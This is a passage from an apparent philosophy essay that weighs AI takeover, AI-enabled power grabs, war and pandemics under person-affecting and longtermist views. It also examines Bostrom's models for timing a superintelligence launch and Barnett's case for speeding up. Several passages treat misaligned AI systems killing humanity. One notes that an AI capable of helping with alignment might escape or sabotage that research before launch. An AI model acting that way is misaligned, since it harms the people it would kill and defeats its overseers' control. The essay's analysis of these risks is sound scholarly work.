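*Actualism* counts everyone who ever actually exists, and Greaves thinks it is perhaps the most popular of the three. It gives full weight to the woman killed in 2050 and removes the timing correction. All of the nearly 4.9 billion deaths from a takeover in 2050 would count, and the count for each of the other three events would rise in the same proportion.

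Under actualism, how bad an event is can depend on whether it happens, if the event also changes who lives afterwards. Suppose a dictator uses AI to take permanent control of the world. The people who live under the regime are then actual, and the people who would have lived in freedom are not. Only the regime's subjects count among later people, so if their lives are worth living, actualism implies that the dictatorship is better than the freedom it replaced. If the power grab fails, actualism implies the opposite. Greaves makes the same objection with a choice between a blissful future population and a mediocre one. A ranking of risks should help people decide which catastrophes to prevent, and it can't do that if the badness of a catastrophe depends on whether they prevent it.

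### People who would not otherwise have existed

Parfit called the difficulty underlying these cases the *non-identity problem* and introduced it by comparing two women. Ruth is pregnant, and her child has a disease that will cause death at 40 instead of 80 unless she takes a painless treatment. Refusing the treatment would be worse for her child. Clare is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disease and die at 40, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child who lives to 80. Most people think Clare should wait. Yet not waiting would make nobody worse off, because the child she conceives now would have a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed.

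Whole societies can be in Clare's position. In one of Parfit's examples, a community chooses a cheap energy policy that warms the planet, and centuries later floods and heat waves kill many people. The policy changed who met whom and when they had children. None of the victims would have existed under the expensive policy, so the cheap one did not make them worse off.

A lasting power grab has the same structure. Within a century or so, no one living under the regime would have been born without it. If these people's lives were cramped and fearful but still worth living, the power grab would not have been worse for any of them. On a *narrow* person-affecting view, which asks whether an outcome is worse for particular people, the harm then falls almost entirely on those alive when the dictator took over. The P × D score is narrow in this way, which is one reason the power grab comes last in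 the table. The score also leaves out harms to the first generation other than death.

Parfit thought such results gave decisive reasons to reject narrow views. He defended the *No Difference View*, on which an outcome where people are worse off is just as bad whether the better outcome would contain the same people or different ones. Other philosophers hold a two-tier view, on which the loss still counts when the people would be different, but for less than if particular people suffered it.

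The philosopher David Boonin accepts that choosing the worse-off population makes things go much worse but denies that the choice is wrong. He compares it to failing to give a small sum that would save a distant child, which most people think regrettable but permissible. Parfit replied that it is wrong to make things go much worse if an alternative would be worse for nobody and have no other moral flaw. The dispute matters less for ranking risks than for judging people's conduct, because the ranking measures how bad outcomes are, and Boonin and Parfit agree on that.

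Person-affecting views that accept Parfit's point are called *wide*, and they move the power grab much higher in the ranking. If a free society and a permanent tyranny would contain equal numbers of people over the next thousand years, a wide view counts the whole difference in their wellbeing. It does not count the good lives that extinction prevents, because nobody lives in place of the missing people. A takeover that kills everyone therefore gets no extra weight from the future, and one that leaves a few million survivors gets only a little. A bloodless but permanent dictatorship over a large population could rank as worse than either, despite having the fewest deaths in the table.

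### Bad lives count and good lives do not

Many people who are indifferent to creating more happy people would still object to creating miserable ones. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) defines this *procreation asymmetry* for a choice between creating nobody and creating some extra people, with no effect on anyone else. If the extra people would certainly have lives not worth living, we ought not to create them. If they would certainly have good lives, we may create them but don't have to.

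There is a strong case for the asymmetry. If you could either feed a starving child or create an extra happy one, it seems obvious that you should feed the starving child. On the total view, there is no deep difference between the two benefits, and this makes enormous demands on the living. Thomas supposes that a good future would contain 10²⁰ lives. Replacing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction with a one-in-a-billion chance of that future is then worth 100 billion lives. That is more than ten times the number of people now alive, so the total view would justify destroying all their wellbeing for it. People who reject this are not just being selfish or short-sighted, since they think a person about to die has a complaint that a person who never exists does not.

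A simple version of the asymmetry seems to imply that we should choose extinction. On the *harm-minimisation view*, the harm an option does to someone is how much better off they would have been under the option best for them, and we should choose the option with the least total harm. Nonexistence counts as a wellbeing of zero. Suppose we could create two people with a wellbeing of 10 and one with −1, or create no one. Creating them does no harm to the first two and one unit of harm to the third, while creating no one harms nobody, so we ought to create none of them. Since any long future will contain some bad lives, it seems that we ought to have no future at all.

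Uncertainty makes this worse. Thomas imagines a possible child who will have an excellent life, at level 100, unless a tossed coin lands on its edge, in which case her life will be very slightly bad. If we minimise expected harm, we must not create her, because creating her carries some chance of harming her and not creating her carries none. Since any child might have a bad life, the rule forbids having children at all.

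Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that the asymmetry itself doesn't have these consequences. The argument for extinction depends on the assumption that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall, which people who accept the asymmetry have independent reasons to deny. Suppose one person has wellbeing at level 5, and we add another at level 1, which is supposed to be neutral. Moving both to level 4 must then be an improvement, since the same two people have more wellbeing in total and share it equally. The result is therefore no worse than the starting point, even though the original person has lost a unit and the only other change is a supposedly neutral new life. John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out bad things. It can likewise cancel out the badness of some miserable lives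 if enough good ones come with them.

Mogensen adds that neutrality about adding people can cancel out good things too. Suppose again that one person is at level 5, and compare a second outcome in which that person rises to 6 and a new person exists at level 1. The second outcome can't be better than the first, even though it seems better and the existing person gains. This is because a third outcome, with both people at level 5, would be better than the second but differs from the first only by a neutral addition.

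This is awkward for anyone who thinks the asymmetry doesn't affect the ordinary reasons extinction is bad. Surviving the next few decades would benefit eight billion existing people and also lead to a great many new lives. If those new lives can cancel out the benefit, it is hard to say that survival is better than extinction, even for someone who cares mainly about people alive now.

Mogensen also points out that the case for extinction, even if it worked, would be a case for ending all lives that can go badly, not only human ones. An engineered pandemic that killed every human would probably spare distantly related animals, because pathogens do not pass easily between them and us. However, AI systems that boiled the oceans through industrial expansion would kill almost everything.

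### Thomas's way of handling uncertainty

Thomas tries to build a complete theory that keeps the asymmetry without these results. The theory is about what we ought to choose, not which outcome is better. "Better than" is transitive (if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third), but Thomas accepts that "ought to choose" may not be. In Mogensen's example, we can say that we ought to raise the existing person to 6 and create someone at 1 if the only alternative is to leave things as they are. We can keep that verdict even though a third option would be better still.

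Two principles apply to choices under uncertainty. Under the first, we should treat two options alike if each person faces the same odds of the same results in both. Under the second, we should treat them alike if, however the uncertainty turns out, the same number of people would end up at each level of wellbeing. In a simplified version of one of Thomas's cases, we can create three people, and a fair draw will give one of them a slightly bad life and the other two very good ones. This is an excellent gamble for each person, but whichever way the draw goes, one of the three lives will be bad. So if we may create a person whose life will probably go well, we may also create a population that will certainly contain some bad lives, as long as the average is good. Thomas thinks the principle about individual gambles is clearly close to right, and uses it to support the more contested one about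 groups.

People who accept all this can still disagree on two points. One is whether to take a narrow or a wide view of non-identity cases. The other is whether good new lives can justify a cost to people who exist anyway. On a *hard* version they cannot, however small the cost. On a *soft* version they can, so long as total wellbeing does not fall. The narrow, soft theory is the one Thomas finds most natural. It compares two options with the formula

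(N + B) offset by G,

where N is the difference in expected wellbeing for people who exist either way, B is the difference for extra people with bad lives, and G is the difference for extra people with good lives. "Offset" means that G can cancel a reason pointing the other way, down to zero, but can't create a reason of its own. The narrow, hard theory uses N + (B offset by G), so that good new lives can make up for bad new lives but not for losses to existing people.

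Comparing options in pairs can lead in a circle. Suppose there are three options. In the first, Adam lives alone at wellbeing level 100. In the second, Adam, Eve and Cain all live at 105. In the third, Adam has 95 while Eve and Cain have 125. On the narrow, hard theory, we ought to prefer the second option to the first by 5 units, the third to the second by 30, and the first to the third by 5. Thomas borrows a solution from voting theory, which compares chains of these preferences by their weakest step. The third option is preferred to the second by 30, while the chain favoring the second over the third, which goes through the first, has steps of only 5. This rules out the second option. The first and third are both permissible because the chains between them have a weakest step of 5 in each direction.

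Thomas then applies the four theories to the long-run future. In the example, the status quo probably leads to a great future with 10²⁰ good lives, but there are small, equal chances of extinction and of a drab future with just as many people, whose lives are on average barely worth living. We can remove either the risk of extinction or the risk of the drab future, at the same cost to people now alive. Thomas assumes that both options are equally good on the total view, and that the bad lives in the drab future matter more in expectation than the cost.

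| Thomas's theory | Does it matter who exists? | May good new lives cost existing people anything? | Permissible choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | Yes | Yes | Prevent extinction or prevent the drab future |
| Narrow, hard | Yes | No | Prevent the drab future |
| Wide, hard | No | No | Prevent the drab future |
| Wide, soft | No | Yes | Prevent extinction or prevent the drab future |

As one would expect from the asymmetry, none of the theories requires us to prevent extinction. More surprisingly, none of them lets us do nothing. Each gives the distant future great weight because of the bad lives it might contain. This result is somewhat fragile, since Thomas mentions a variant of the narrow, hard theory that requires doing nothing, and rejects it only tentatively.

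### What the asymmetry does to the four risks

In Thomas's example, preventing extinction makes living people worse off, whereas preventing an AI takeover would save their lives. If the future contained no bad lives, N would be the wellbeing of eight billion people, G would count in the same direction, and there would be nothing to offset. All four theories would then measure an extinction only by its victims' losses, much as the deaths-only ranking does.

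The narrow, soft theory gives a disturbing answer if even a small fraction of future lives are bad. At one in a million, a future of 10²⁰ people would contain 100 trillion bad lives, and B would far outweigh the interests of the eight billion people now alive. The many good lives could cancel that reason against survival, but could not restore the reason in favour of it. On this theory alone, it would be permissible to let AI kill everyone. Thomas sets aside rights and other considerations that might forbid this, but the theory seems clearly wrong as an account of how bad the deaths are. The narrow, hard theory avoids the problem by keeping N separate, and someone who came to person-affecting ethics out of concern for living people has good reason to prefer it.

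Counting bad lives also changes the ranking of the four events. If, as before, half of all power grabs would become permanent, the chance of a permanent regime by 2050 is 2.5%. If such a regime made one life in a million bad, and a free future would have had no bad lives, the expected number of bad lives would be 2.5 trillion, more than 6,000 times the expected deaths from a takeover. Good lives under the regime do not offset these bad lives, because the free future would have at least as many good lives. On Thomas's narrow theories, the power grab therefore moves from last place to possibly first.

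An AI takeover that leads to the same kind of future could rank as high as a power grab. The main inputs make a takeover twice as likely as a power grab, so the two tie if a quarter of takeovers would lead to futures as large and as bad. A small surviving human population would not make a future that large, but digital minds might. Mogensen notes that their makers could copy them cheaply and reliably, and that their lives could be extremely good or extremely bad. Any estimate of whether AI systems in control of the world would create minds that suffer, or whether a human dictator would be any less likely to, is close to guesswork.

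War and pandemics rank well behind. Even if all of their long-run loss came from a permanent regime of this kind, the chance of one would be about 0.1% from war and 0.05% from a pandemic. The asymmetry therefore removes most of the advantage misuse gained from counting deaths. Supporters of the asymmetry also have to rely, as longtermists do, on forecasts of who will rule and how people will live many centuries from now.

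## Adding the benefits that existing people would lose

An AI takeover could leave most people alive and still be a disaster for them. If well-managed superintelligence would have cured their diseases and reversed ageing, survivors who never get those treatments would die much earlier than they otherwise would have. Ranking risks by number of deaths leaves out this loss, but person-affecting views can count it in full because it falls on people who are alive now.

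The size of the loss depends on how much people would have gained from AI. Bostrom uses the figures of 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it to work out when to launch it, but they also work for ranking risks.

### What each event takes from people alive today

In the example, the takeover kills half of humanity, and each person killed loses 1,400 years. Each survivor still has about 40 years left and loses the other 1,360. The average loss is 0.5 × 1,400 + 0.5 × 1,360 = 1,380 years, or about 99% of the 1,400 years at stake.

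A power grab kills only 1% of people in the example, but the new ruler might reserve the medicine for supporters. If half the survivors never receive it, the average loss is 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 0.5 × 1,360, which is about 687 years, or 49%. The one-half figure is a guess. Survivors of a war or a pandemic are assumed to rebuild and receive the medicine anyway, so the loss from those events is the share of people killed. Each event's new score is its loss multiplied by its probability.

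| Event by 2050 (illustrative) | Share of the stakes lost | Score, main inputs | Score, low-takeover inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | 99% | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| Power grab | 49% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| AI-driven great-power war | 20% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

With the main inputs, this order matches a longtermist's ranking of the events by long-run loss. The power grab has risen from last place to second, and its score is about 50 times as high as before. Someone who cares only about people alive today can therefore agree with a longtermist about which catastrophes to fear most.

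Once the lost benefits are counted, the number of deaths in a takeover hardly matters. A takeover that killed nobody but left everyone without the medicine would score 9.7%, and one that killed everyone would score 10%. Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill 50% of people on average, and Levin estimates 89%. Using Levin's estimate instead of Greenblatt's nearly doubles the score when only deaths count, but it makes almost no difference to this ranking.

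The ranking still depends on the probability of a takeover. When lost benefits are counted as well as deaths, the takeover outranks the pandemic if its probability is above about 0.5% and war if it is above about 1%, half the thresholds for deaths alone. To outrank the power grab, it needs a probability of about 2.5%, up from 0.1%. With the low-takeover inputs, the takeover falls to the bottom, practically level with the pandemic, whereas a longtermist using the same inputs would still put it second. The two rankings therefore match under the main inputs but not under the low-takeover ones.

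### How sturdy the new order is

Few people value a year of life in the 31st century as much as next year. Bostrom allows for this with a yearly discount of 3%, a common figure in economics. The rate reflects only impatience, since the model accounts separately for the chance of dying before a benefit arrives. At that rate, 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 23. A survivor of a takeover then loses about 30% of what was at stake instead of 97%. The takeover's score falls to 6.5% and the power grab's to 0.8%, so war, still at 1.0%, moves into second place.

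That result assumes that everyone lives for exactly the average time. Bostrom's formulas instead use constant death rates, so some people die soon and others live far beyond the average. With discounting, a life is then worth about 18 years without superintelligence and about 33 with it. The power grab scores 1.1% and stays just ahead of war. The actual spread of lifespans lies between these two cases. If people's remaining years ranged evenly from 0 to 80, the power grab would score about 0.95%, practically a tie with war.

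| Assumption about the benefits (main inputs) | Takeover | Power grab | War | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: count deaths only | 5.0% | 0.05% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1,400 years, no discount | 9.9% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 3% discount, everyone lives the average time | 6.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 3% discount, constant death rates | 7.2% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| As above, and life with superintelligence is twice as good | 8.6% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
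| 60 years instead of 1,400, no discount | 6.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1,400 years, no discount, and the ruler shares with everyone | 9.9% | 0.05% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Superintelligence might make life better as well as longer, such as by ending poverty and chronic pain. If a year of life afterwards is worth two years today, as Bostrom assumes in most of the later calculations, the power grab again ranks clearly ahead of war, even with the discount.

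Without a discount, the power grab outranks war as long as the people it shuts out would otherwise have gained more than about 25 years each, far less than they would gain from lives of 1,400 years. An increase from 40 to 60 years falls just short. But someone who gives only a 5% chance that superintelligence would deliver the full 1,400 years should still expect a gain of 68 years, well above the threshold. Doubt about the medicine therefore changes the ranking only for someone who is almost certain it won't deliver such gains, or who also discounts the distant future.

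How the ruler behaves matters more. A power grab outranks war only if it denies the medicine to at least about a fifth of the survivors, and it outranks the pandemic only if it denies the medicine to at least about a tenth. A dictator who controlled machines that could produce almost anything might share the medicine, since doing so would cost little and make the regime popular. Life under such a regime could still be terrible, but the harm would be people's lost freedom, which life-years don't measure.

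Bostrom's simplest model has only two outcomes after a launch, a long life or death, and leaves out a long life of misery. If a regime used life-extending medicine to keep people alive for 1,400 years that were as bad as ordinary years are good, each victim would lose 2,800 years' worth of wellbeing, twice as much as someone killed. A power grab that did this to everyone would score 10%, about the same as the takeover. This assumption is extreme, but life extension could make a tyranny much worse, even for the generation alive when it began.

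AI systems that took over might also share the benefits with people. Greenblatt thinks they would quite likely have at least a faint motive to keep people alive, and a slightly stronger motive might lead them to provide medicine too. If every survivor of a takeover received that medicine, the takeover's score would fall back to 5%, which would still rank first under the main inputs.

The scores for war may be too low. A war that killed a fifth of humanity might set AI back by decades, and many survivors would die of old age during the delay. War would rank above the power grab if about three-eighths of its survivors died before the medicine arrived. Since only about a fifth of today's population will have died by 2050, the delay would have to be long, perhaps 40 years. Rebuilding a ruined world economy might take that long, though replacing wrecked chip factories might not.

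### A permanent ban would also be a catastrophe

The same calculation applies to a world that never builds superintelligence. Everyone lives out their 40 years and loses the other 1,360, or 97% of the stakes. By this measure, a permanent ban on superintelligence is almost as bad as a takeover that kills half of humanity. Anyone who ranks takeover first because of lost benefits must also count a ban, or even a long delay, as a huge loss.

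Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without surgery. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which critics often use. About 170,000 people die every day, so refusing to build superintelligence is not a safe choice either.

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If x is the chance that a launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

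(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%. The general rule allows for differences in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. The threshold is 98.6% if life afterwards is twice as good and 99.7% if it is ten times as good. If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the threshold is 33.3% with no change in quality and 66.7% if life is twice as good.

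These thresholds apply to a disaster that kills everyone at once. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk of *misaligned* superintelligence could be higher, possibly as high as 100% on these assumptions, because some people might survive it. If a takeover killed nobody and people lived out their 40 years, they would lose no life-years compared with a ban, but 97% of the stakes compared with AI that goes well. People who disagree about how bad a takeover would be for the living may be using different baselines. A ranking of risks needs AI that goes well as its baseline, because it measures how much is lost if things go wrong.

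### How long to wait

Hardly anyone faces a choice between launching today and never launching. Safety research may lower the risk over time, but people die while it continues. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, and life expectancy for a launch after t years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first term is the years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best launch date is the one that makes E(t) largest. Rearranging Bostrom's solution shows that it comes when the risk has fallen to

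(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and this launch level is about 19%. If it removes half the risk each year, the level is about 3%, because a short wait then reduces the risk a lot. If it removes only 1% a year, the level is about 69%, because people would die faster than the risk fell. A yearly discount adds to the denominator, which lowers the acceptable risk and lengthens the wait.

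| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None (none) | None (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
| 50% | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

The table gives Bostrom's best delays, with the delays for a 3% discount rate in brackets. Most are under 20 years even when the starting risk is very high. Very long delays are best only when the risk is high and falls slowly.

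Counting improvements in quality of life shortens the waits, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount and safety progress of 10% a year, no improvement in quality, however large, justifies launching at a risk above about 34%, because waiting still improves a person's chance of surviving to enjoy the better life. Large gains in quality can also reverse the effect of discounting so that it favours an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin sooner.

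People may value a second century of life less than the first, and few would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Bostrom models this with a standard utility curve from health economics, in which multiplying the years by 10 multiplies their value by about 5.5. With the 3% discount and life twice as good, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the model gives a wait of 8.4 years and a launch at a risk of about 21%. The curve hardly changes the ranking of the four events. Without a discount, survivors of a takeover still lose about 93% of the value at stake.

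Bostrom's model greatly overstates the number of lives lost to a short delay. Remaining lifespans average 40 years, so he sets the yearly death rate at 1/40, or 2.5%, from the start. The actual rate is under 0.8%, or about 62 million deaths a year (170,000 a day), because most people alive today are young enough that their deaths lie decades away. At a rate of 2.5%, 45% of them would die by 2050, but UN projections imply about a fifth. A constant rate of 0.9% matches those projections much better. With that rate, a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the same formula gives a wait of nearly ten years instead of eight months. The 40-year average may be right for comparing a launch with a permanent ban.

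### A quick approach and a short pause

Bostrom's fuller model focuses less on the death rate and more on when safety research is most productive. It divides time into the period before developers can build AGI and a possible pause between having a working system and deploying it widely. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors until the system exists. They can then test it directly and use it in their research, so progress is fast at first and slows as they run out of easy problems. In the illustrative numbers, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, then at 5% or 10% for five years and 2% after that.

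With these numbers, the best pause is usually short. If AGI is five years away and safety research removes 5% of the risk a year until then, a starting risk of 20% justifies a pause of about nine months, and a starting risk of 50% justifies about 16 months. If the decision-maker could also speed up the years before AGI, it would be best to launch 3.7 years earlier than planned, because safety improves little in those years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developing AGI quickly and then pausing before launch.

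The conclusion depends on a burst of safety progress once researchers have the real system. If having it doesn't help them much, the case for hurrying to build it fails, and the earlier years become as useful as the later ones. The burst also has to come while people can still keep the system contained. In Bostrom's model, the danger begins when developers launch the system, but a system capable enough to help solve alignment might be capable enough to escape or sabotage the research before then.

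In one version of Bostrom's model, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is and test it repeatedly as the safety work advances. A system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time, so the tests can reveal a very dangerous system but not distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom finds that launching early after good results and waiting after bad ones always does better than setting a fixed launch date, provided that the people in charge act on the results.

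Medical progress without superintelligence would make waiting less harmful. If death rates fell to the level of a healthy 20-year-old just as AGI became possible, the 50% starting risk in the five-year case would justify a pause of 6.3 years instead of about 16 months. The ranking of risks wouldn't change much unless that medicine also reached people living under a dictator or a rogue AI, in which case those people would lose less.

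People also differ in how long they can wait. A 90-year-old with a failing heart has much to gain from an early launch and little to lose, while a healthy child can wait decades for a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many ethicists would, generally favours an earlier launch, since the poor and sick tend to have fewer years left. This assumes that the poor and sick would receive the benefits. If early superintelligence mainly benefited rich countries, poor and sick people elsewhere would face the risks of an early launch and gain little from it.

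### Barnett's case for speeding up

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, takes the premise further than Bostrom does and argues for speeding up AI development because faster medical progress and greater prosperity would help billions of people alive today. Barnett considers these the only effects that anyone can predict with much confidence. People don't accept a devastating war because of benefits calculated to arrive over the next billion years, and Barnett sees no reason to treat AI differently.

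Longtermists reply that extinction is different because it permanently cuts off an enormous future. Barnett answers that this argument applies better to an asteroid, which would leave a dead planet, than to AI. AI systems that wiped out humanity would presumably build a civilisation of their own and might spread through space. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed but would not end the prospects of intelligent life. The argument depends on whether an AI civilisation would have any value, which Barnett thinks likely and many longtermists doubt.

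Barnett weighs the risk to the eight billion people alive today against the lives that AI could save. Any system capable of killing everyone would also need to be capable of extraordinary medical research, so a more dangerous system could also bring larger benefits. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in that decade.

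That death toll looks too high. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during a decade of delay, and some of them would die before new treatments reached them anyway. But the correction doesn't change either conclusion. Lowering extinction risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, and about 62 million people die in a year, so a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 points. A one-year delay that lowers the risk by ten points is therefore well worth it, but a ten-year delay that lowers it by one point is not.

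People who share Barnett's ethics can therefore still favour delay. If the risk of takeover is 10%, as in the main inputs, and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the first year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, a benefit slightly larger than the loss from waiting. If the risk is 0.5%, a year of delay lowers it by only 0.05 points, and the loss is about 16 times as large as the benefit. Barnett favours speed because of two factual beliefs: that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, and that delay would hardly lower the risk.

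The second belief rests on the history of technology. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely, found the faults and corrected them. Barnett thinks the same is happening with language models, which have become better at doing what users want. Learning from failures works well when each failure is small compared with the whole, as a plane crash is, but poorly when a failure leaves nobody able to make corrections. A reply to Barnett's essay points out that if society makes technology safe by adapting to it, a slower pace would give it more time to adapt. That seems right, and it suggests that Barnett's evidence supports continuing to deploy AI more strongly than it supports speeding up.

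### Killing 97% to lengthen the lives of the rest

Bostrom adds in a footnote that the risk in the model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A reader replied with the example of a government that could kill 97% of people for certain and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people can expect now, so the simple model favours a massacre that almost everyone would call monstrous.

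The reader then compared this plan with a launch that has a 97% chance of killing everyone. To someone who cares even slightly about humanity's future, the launch seems worse, because the massacre would leave survivors who could have children and rebuild. The reader argued that if the massacre is horrible and the launch is no better, the launch is horrible too.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy would be higher under its assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out how the benefits are distributed and the declining value of extra years, which the later models partly include. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing people and allowing technology to progress, even when the expected results are the same. And he thinks many people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances, whereas in the massacre a few people gain enormously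 and most lose everything.

These replies protect Bostrom from the charge of endorsing a massacre, but the example still shows how much a sum of life-years can leave out. The ranking of the four events has the same problem because it also adds up life-years. A power grab that denies medicine to half the survivors gets almost the same score as one that shares the medicine and kills 49% of people. Most people would think the killing far worse, because they don't equate murder with withholding an extra 1,360 years from someone who will live a normal life. Anyone who agrees should give lost benefits less weight than deaths. But even if a lost extra year counted for a tenth of a lost ordinary year, the extra 1,360 years would still outweigh the ordinary 40 by more than three to one.

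One can also resist the conclusion by denying that the extra centuries have much value. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but life beyond that adds little. The lost benefits then nearly vanish, except for any improvement in people's quality of life, and the ranking is again close to the ranking by deaths. Bostrom thinks people find the view plausible because old age now brings illness, loneliness and declining abilities, none of which would follow if medicine restored people's youth. Even today, most old people value extra time. In a study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

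### What people want besides more years

Another reader objected that life-years leave out much of what existing people care about. Parents want their children to have happy lives, most people don't want the world to end, and many would like to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for one's children favours a later launch but concern for one's parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He added that AI could also make the world easier to understand. He said that people's wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which the paper had put off and might never be finished.

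That last preference could change the answer a great deal. Suppose the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's basic formula then gives a launch after about nine years, at a risk of 32%, with a life expectancy of 774 years. If people alive today were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of humanity's survival, they would wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall by half, to about 16%.

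Existing people's concern for those who come after them fits within a person-affecting view, provided the view counts people's preferences and not just how their lives feel. Counting this concern would give takeovers and power grabs more weight in the ranking, because these are the events most likely to prevent what people hope for later generations. It is unclear how strong the concern is. People say they care about humanity's future, but governments spend far more on today's voters than on reducing the chance of extinction.

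The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the exercise reckless. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would reject the question rather than name 95%, 20% or even 1%. If so, a model that counts missing out on those years as an enormous loss to them may not reflect their values. Insisting that they would want the bargain if they thought clearly is paternalistic, and a mistake here could kill everyone.

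Haggstrom also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but it seems reasonable to him to require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a step. The patient in Bostrom's analogy chooses whether to have the surgery, but in reality a few companies and governments would choose for everybody, including people who don't want it.

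Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision whoever makes it, and that the process is unlikely to be ideal anyway. He describes the person-affecting view as one element that a more plausible view might include, not as the whole truth about ethics. The paper says its analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and it lists ways that a pause could backfire, such as pushing research into military programmes or becoming permanent.

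Haggstrom regards such disclaimers as a way to deny responsibility for a conclusion that readers will take as advice. The complaint is partly fair, since the paper ends with a slogan in favor of moving quickly. But it is about how Bostrom presents the work and doesn't show an error in the calculation. Consent affects who may impose a risk, not how much people would lose if the gamble failed. Someone could accept everything Haggstrom says about consent and still think that survivors of a takeover had lost something worth more than the rest of their natural lives.

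## Valuing the future that extinction or takeover would prevent

Counting deaths or lost benefits covers only the people alive now. Anyone who also cares about people who could come later has to decide how much it matters if they never exist. The argument usually starts from a comparison Parfit made in 1984 between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

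If only deaths count, most people are right that the step from peace to the 99% war is worse than the step from that war to extinction. With eight billion people alive, the first step kills 7.92 billion and the second kills the remaining 80 million, so the first is 99 times as bad. Parfit was thinking about the future that extinction would prevent. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation's possible history were a single day, everything so far would fit into less than a second.

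Parfit expected two groups to agree with him for different reasons. Utilitarians would regret the loss of future people's happiness. Others care less about the sum of happiness than about science, art and progress towards a just world, whose greatest achievements probably lie ahead. So someone can reject the total view and still think that killing the last 1% of people would be a greater loss than killing the first 99%.

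Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors would rebuild. If the long future is worth 1 and the survivors of the 99% war have a chance r of recovering fully, that war leaves a future with an expected worth of r. The gap between peace and the 99% war is then 1 − r, and the gap between the two wars is r. The second gap, which Parfit thought larger, is larger only if recovery is more likely than not, and it is nine times as large if r is 90%. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad, a critic of the case for putting existential risk first, grants that the survivors could rebuild and probably would. But someone who expects 80 million scattered survivors to die out could share all of Parfit's values and still think the first gap larger.

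### How many lives are at stake

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity spread into space. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once, and every second of delay in settling it would prevent more than ten trillion potential lives. The number is far larger if minds can run on computers. Bostrom assumes that machines built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ lives a century.

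Bostrom concludes that total utilitarians should care far more about safety than about developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the delays people can cause, which last years or decades, would lose only a tiny share of the future. If the future would last a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk shortens its expected length by ten million years. A total utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of ten million years to lower the risk by one point.

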